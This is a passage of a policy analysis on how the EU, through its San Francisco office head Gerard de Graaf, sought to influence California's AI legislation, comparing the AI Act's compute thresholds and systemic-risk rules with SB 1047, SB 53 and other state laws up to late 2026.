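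Later in the hearing, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave a better defence of duties on developers. Friedler, like de Graaf, mostly favoured rules based on a technology's impact. But Friedler rejected the claim AI companies sometimes make that they cannot know whether a generative model will cause a particular problem. Companies can test a model for medical misinformation, for example, before they release it. This argument supports regulating models directly, at least in part, and would have helped de Graaf explain why the EU had added its new chapter.

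### Compute as a measure of risk

Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, was the hearing's first witness. Nonnecke praised the EU law as "agnostic to the type of AI" and advised California against legislation aimed at one type. When Bauer-Kahan asked about hard limits on how advanced AI could become, Nonnecke called them infeasible and criticised the White House's 2023 executive order on AI for using "compute power as a proxy for risk". Nonnecke said that companies would stay below the limit and that the field was moving towards models that achieved more with less compute and data, and recommended looking instead at where people applied AI. Bauer-Kahan suggested that much of the EU law did this, and Nonnecke agreed.

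Neither mentioned that the EU law had its own compute threshold, a tenth of the American one, which Smith and colleagues give as 10^26 FLOP. The EU law also required testing for models above its threshold, while the American order only required companies to report tests they had chosen to run. De Graaf, whose panel came next, did not mention the EU threshold either.

The objection applies to the EU threshold too, though its point about efficiency is stronger than its point about evasion. To get under 10^25 FLOP, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to cut its training data from 15 trillion tokens to about 4 trillion, and would probably end up with a worse model. But if better methods gave the same abilities for a quarter of the compute, the total would fall to 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The model would then fall outside the presumption, although it would be no less dangerous.

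The Commission concedes part of this. In its guidelines, it calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" when explaining the lower 10^23 test, but defends it as a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The law also lets the Commission designate an efficient model that is below the higher threshold, and change that threshold to take account of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency".

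Carey (2025), a legal scholar at Stockholm University, finds these remedies inadequate and criticizes the whole idea of systemic risk in *Regulating Uncertainty*. In finance, the term means a chain of failures within the financial system, as in the 2008 crisis. The AI Act stretches it to cover harm that models might do to democracy, public health or society in general, most of which is still speculative. Carey argues that the term has become a stand-in for not knowing what the models will do. The legal test is also unstable, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones and so changes whenever they improve. The list of criteria for designation does not resolve this, since it gives no guidance on how to weigh one against another.

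Carey also sees a gap between the rules for models and the rules for products built on them. The developer of a top-tier model has many duties, but a company that builds a general-purpose product on it has mainly transparency duties unless the product has a high-risk use. Carey reverses the usual criticism of de Graaf's slogan and complains that the EU, having decided to regulate the most powerful models, gives too little attention to the products through which those models would do harm.

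Carey's critique is strongest on what counts as a systemic risk. The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks without specifying which ones, and Carey objects that the companies creating the risks then help to define them. The critique is weaker on legal certainty, because the developer in the example can work out before training that its model will exceed the threshold, whether or not the threshold is well chosen. Carey also writes that the threshold rests on a wrong assumption that smaller models are free of systemic risk, but lawmakers did not assume this, which is why they gave the Commission the power to designate smaller models.

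By 2026 the practical complaint was that the threshold would catch too many models. Carey had put the number of models above it at around 25 in 2025. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The amendments in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) did not change the threshold, and it was still 10^25 in the European Commission's text of 27 July.

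A higher threshold would relieve developers whose models are no longer among the most advanced, but more of the efficient models that worried Nonnecke would fall below it. The Commission would have to rely more on designating models individually. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold as a priority for 2026 and work on the systemic-risk criteria as a lower priority.

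## Spring 2024 to December 2026: de Graaf's case to California, and the rules in force

De Graaf kept returning to Sacramento after the February hearing, and the Daily Journal's *Meet Gerard de Graaf, the EU's man in California* (2024) called him "a regular" there. In April 2024 he met Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks again. He also met two state senators, Scott Wiener, who had written a bill on advanced AI models, and Tom Umberg, who chaired the Judiciary Committee. The April visit was at least the sixth that he or other EU officials had made to Sacramento in two months, according to a CalMatters interview reprinted by Piedmont Exedra.

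He made his case in that interview and in another with MLex, both in May 2024, the month the Council gave the AI Act its final approval.

### The argument for common rules

De Graaf started from the fact that AI companies sell their products worldwide. If governments define AI differently, a product can fall under the law in one place and not in another. He told CalMatters that convergence was "almost impossible" if the definitions were very different to begin with, and that his office had worked on the wording with Bauer-Kahan and Umberg. He told Miller (2024), in *US states building on EU framework for AI regulation*, that American states also needed to coordinate with one another. His office had a map of the 43 states where lawmakers had introduced AI bills that year.

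De Graaf's advice on defining AI had the clearest result of any part of his case. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 2885, a bill by Bauer-Kahan that put one definition of AI into several state laws. The definition covers systems that infer how to produce outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives", which is close to the OECD wording that de Graaf had recommended in February. He was not the only influence, since Umberg's committee also drew on the OECD itself and on American federal agencies.

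De Graaf also responded to fears that regulation would hold the industry back. "I always say it's bad rules that stifle innovation," he told Miller, adding that good rules can support it and often do.

He called the relationship with California "a two-way street". In February he had told the Assembly committee that his colleagues in Brussels were following its bills "very closely". But he gave no example of anything the EU had taken from California, and most of the influence on record went the other way. EU officials gave several presentations to a working group of legislators from different states. The group's work helped produce Colorado's AI law of May 2024, the first state law to build on the EU's risk-based approach. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, described the thinking as "well the EU is doing it, so we can do it".

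### Three bills and "70-80%" of the AI Act

California's lawmakers had proposed more than 100 AI bills by then. De Graaf wanted them to cut the number, and he concentrated on three, which had all passed their first chamber in May. He told CalMatters that together they were "probably at 70-80% of what we cover in the AI Act". Miller gives the figure as about 80% and reports that de Graaf was advising lawmakers on all three.

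| Bill | What it would have done | Closest part of the AI Act | How it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan) | Made businesses and state agencies test automated decision tools and report the results, to prevent discrimination | Duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Did not address police use of AI |
| SB 1047 (Wiener) | Made developers of the largest models adopt safeguards against threats to public safety | The tier for models with systemic risk | Left out less powerful general-purpose models |
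| AB 3211 (Wicks) | Made online platforms watermark AI-generated images and video | Transparency duties for AI-generated content | Could have ended up stricter than the Act |

De Graaf did not explain how he reached his figure, but it is defensible as a rough count of topics. The high-risk rules take up much of the Act, and the bills had some provisions on high-risk systems, the most powerful models and synthetic content.

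It is too high as a measure of legal duties. None of the three bills matched the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. AB 2930 dealt with discrimination, while the Act's high-risk rules also require accuracy, security and human oversight. The bills also had no real equivalent of the Act's duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. A firm whose tool ranked job applicants would have had to test it for bias, but the developer of the underlying text model would not have had to tell the firm anything about the training data. AB 2013, which was not one of de Graaf's three bills, does require developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it has applied since 1 January 2026.

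The estimate resembles his earlier remark that the American AI Bill of Rights was a "carbon copy" of the AI Act. This time he said "probably", and he was describing bills that would have been binding, unlike the AI Bill of Rights.

### SB 1047 and the systemic-risk tier

SB 1047 was the only one of the three aimed at the models themselves. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, according to *Empires of Exceptionalism*, a critical paper by Lee-Makiyama and Lozano for the Brussels think tank ECIPE. The compute threshold was ten times the AI Act's, and the bill added a cost test. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is in the EU's top tier but would have been well outside the Californian bill. A model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would have needed about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach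 10^26.

SB 1047 also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The Commission later set its cut-off at a third of the original model's compute. For an original trained with exactly 10^26 operations, that is 3.3 × 10^25, close to SB 1047's threshold.

The Californian bill was stricter than the AI Act for the few developers it covered. It would have required them to be able to shut a model down completely and to undergo outside audits, neither of which is among the four duties in Article 55 of the Act. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm.

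SB 1047 covered a narrower range of harms than the AI Act. The bill dealt with "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and comparable acts by a model operating on its own. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also extends to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Davies, in *A big win for the EU?*, that the European concept "captures more stuff", including structural discrimination. Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser who had worked on the AI Act, was more impressed by the bill's detail and called it "a good update of the EU approach from 2023".

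Both had a point in 2024, but Uuk's has weakened since. The EU's code of practice, published in 2025, lists four risks that developers of top-tier models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. The first three are close to the risks SB 1047 covered. Developers who follow the code must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not on the mandatory list.

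The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. De Graaf then appeared on the Euractiv podcast episode *Brussels boots on the ground in San Francisco* with Pierre Larouche, a law professor at the University of Montreal. Euractiv wrote in its summary that the Commission was in "direct" and "intensive" collaboration with California's legislators and that the new bill could "strengthen" and "complement" the EU's rules. Euractiv does not attribute the quoted words to either guest, so they are not reliable evidence of de Graaf's own view of SB 1047.

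### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense that AI was under control. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company deployed its system in a high-risk setting. De Graaf had told the Assembly much the same in February, when he said that the EU regulates uses and not the technology as such. Nothing suggests that Newsom got the idea from him, but a legislator who had heard only de Graaf's opening overview could have taken it as an argument against SB 1047.

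AB 2930 and AB 3211 did not become law in 2024 either. None of the three bills behind the 70–80% estimate survived the year.

Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should govern advanced models. The group's March 2025 report became the basis of a new Wiener bill, SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

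SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the shutdown and audit requirements. Large developers must write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). George, Dahl and colleagues, lawyers at Freshfields, call the law narrower than the AI Act but find overlapping duties on transparency, governance and incident reporting. They advise companies covered by both to plan for the differences. The two sets of rules have moved closer together, but developers don't yet have the single set of expectations de Graaf had argued for.

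It is hard to say how much the EU influenced this. One link is Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who was a lead writer of the Californian report and a vice-chair of the group that drafted the EU's code. The exchange de Graaf had described did take place in this case, but through a researcher rather than his office.

De Graaf and his deputy, Joanna Smolinska, also told CalMatters that if California legislated, it could set the standard for the rest of the United States. That forecast has held up better than the 70–80% estimate. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on advanced models, and GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the three states' laws look deliberately coordinated. The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, brings back the independent audits that California had dropped. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus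 is emerging that developers should publish and apply safety plans, despite federal opposition to state rules.

### Does regulation hold back innovation?

NetChoice, a trade association that lobbies for light regulation of technology, opposed importing any EU law. In *California looks to Europe to rein in AI*, an AFP report published by eNCA, NetChoice's general counsel, Carl Szabo, described the European approach as "we must ban the technology". He said a ban would not work because "bad guys don't follow the law".

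The first claim is wrong, because the AI Act bans only a short list of uses. Szabo's second argument has some force against a ban on deepfakes, whose makers are often anonymous, but much less against duties for model developers, which are identifiable companies with lawyers and a lot to lose.

In the same report, Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, said the company felt "good about where the AI Act ended up". Adobe was already assessing the risks of its AI products before release. This is some evidence that a large company can cope with the Act, but it is weak evidence about a start-up with no legal department.

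Lee-Makiyama and Lozano make a more serious argument, that the EU needed a binding law for reasons peculiar to Europe. Without one, its member states would have competed to attract companies with lax rules, and the EU would have had no good way to restrain abuses by national governments. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano think Europe has few lessons for American states, because those states already have enforceable constitutional rights and laws against discrimination and fraud.

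Part of this supports de Graaf's case. He too was worried about conflicting rules, and the United States had a similar problem, with AI bills in more than 40 states. But a Californian law can't solve that problem unless other states copy it or Congress acts. The point about existing law is also incomplete. A job applicant can sue over discrimination whether or not an employer used AI, but will have trouble proving it if nobody had to test the tool or keep records.

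The authors also warn that companies may withhold products from Europe. Their examples are Meta, which held back an advanced model in 2024, and Apple, which delayed a set of AI features. But they say Meta's difficulties included the EU's privacy law and Apple's concerned the Digital Markets Act. Those cases support a complaint about EU digital regulation as a whole more than a complaint about the AI Act, whose duties for model developers did not yet apply.

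De Graaf's reply, that bad rules stifle innovation and good ones support it, is hard to disagree with but doesn't help anyone tell the two apart. Magnus Brunner, the EU's commissioner for internal affairs, gave a fuller answer at a San Francisco conference in April 2026. He told Axios that the AI Act, in contrast to the state-by-state approach in the United States, provides the "guardrails" people need to trust AI (*Inside Europe's AI playbook*, 2026).

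The following month, about 100 European founders, investors and professionals met the president of the European Parliament, Roberta Metsola, at an event run by de Graaf's office. According to the office's account on the EEAS website, many said the main obstacles to growth were access to finance and the fragmentation of the European market. The office is an interested party, and founders at an EU event may be friendlier to the EU than most. Still, fragmentation is a reason for common rules, as de Graaf had argued.

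The Commission has accepted that some of its rules needed cutting. In early 2025 it withdrew a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and in April 2026 Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, took a message about simplification to San Francisco.

### What he told developers

De Graaf's arguments to lawmakers are much better documented than anything he said to the people who build AI. He appeared before them on 14 November 2024, when he joined a panel on the AI Act at the San Francisco office of the software company SAP, as announced in BABN's *Navigating the Future of AI* (2024). A recap by another of the groups involved, GABA's *Navigating the Future of AI*, reports that defenders of the Act on the panel argued that regulation creates trust and that people underrate Europe's strength in fields such as healthcare and clean technology, while others feared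 that Europe would fall behind. It does not attribute these views to individual speakers.

In April 2025 he spoke at Stanford University on whether Europe should "regulate or innovate". That October he was on a panel at San Francisco's Commonwealth Club with a Microsoft manager and a critic of regulation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The organisers' listings, CISAC's *Europe and AI* (2025) and Commonwealth Club's *Beyond the Myth* (2025), give the topics and speakers but not what he said.

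His office left the details of the model rules to specialists. In November 2024 it invited Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, to discuss the draft code of practice. It held another session on 3 October 2025, four days after Newsom signed SB 53. For that session, the EU Office in San Francisco's *Brussels to the Bay* lists Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired part of the code's drafting, and Lauro Langosco of the AI Office, who presented the code. De Graaf is not listed as a speaker at either event.

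The office's website still listed him as its head in late November 2026. He has made no known public statement on the final code or the Commission's enforcement of the model rules.

### The code of practice

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties for new models took effect on 2 August. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and may face closer scrutiny, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025).

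American companies had criticized the code while it was still a draft. GZERO Media reported that Joel Kaplan of Meta complained of "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements" and that Google's Kent Walker called it a "step in the wrong direction". Meta did not sign the code, but Google did, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

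A talk published by the research group FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, describes the signatories as most of the companies "that matter" and notes that the code focuses mainly on outcomes, which leaves developers some freedom over methods. The signatures show that the leading developers could accept the requirements, at least on paper, but not that compliance is cheap or that the companies comply.

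In October 2025, Dutch privacy investigators who had looked into chatbots' election advice shared their findings with the Commission. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *OpenAI, xAI, Mistral get a shot across the bows* that the findings appeared to show early breaches of the model rules by all three companies. The Commission could not yet enforce those rules, so the immediate risk to the companies was mainly from lawsuits.

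### Enforcement since August 2026

That changed on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to investigate model developers and enforce their duties, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes. It can now demand access to a model to test it. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

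De Graaf had warned the Assembly in 2024 that the office would struggle to recruit experts. Thirty-six people is a small team for the job if tens of models pass the systemic-risk threshold, as observers expected in 2026. But they are only part of the AI Office, and developers do much of the testing themselves.

The EU says the law is strong enough because it requires companies to assess and reduce risks or face large fines or even bans, according to AFP's report in Digital Journal, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, repeated a theme of de Graaf's when she told Axios (2026) that the United States often addresses "very similar concerns" through state laws and court cases.

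In November 2026, after reports of safety incidents involving advanced AI, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their models. It now also has the power to demand access to a company's models and to fine the company, both much stronger steps than asking questions.
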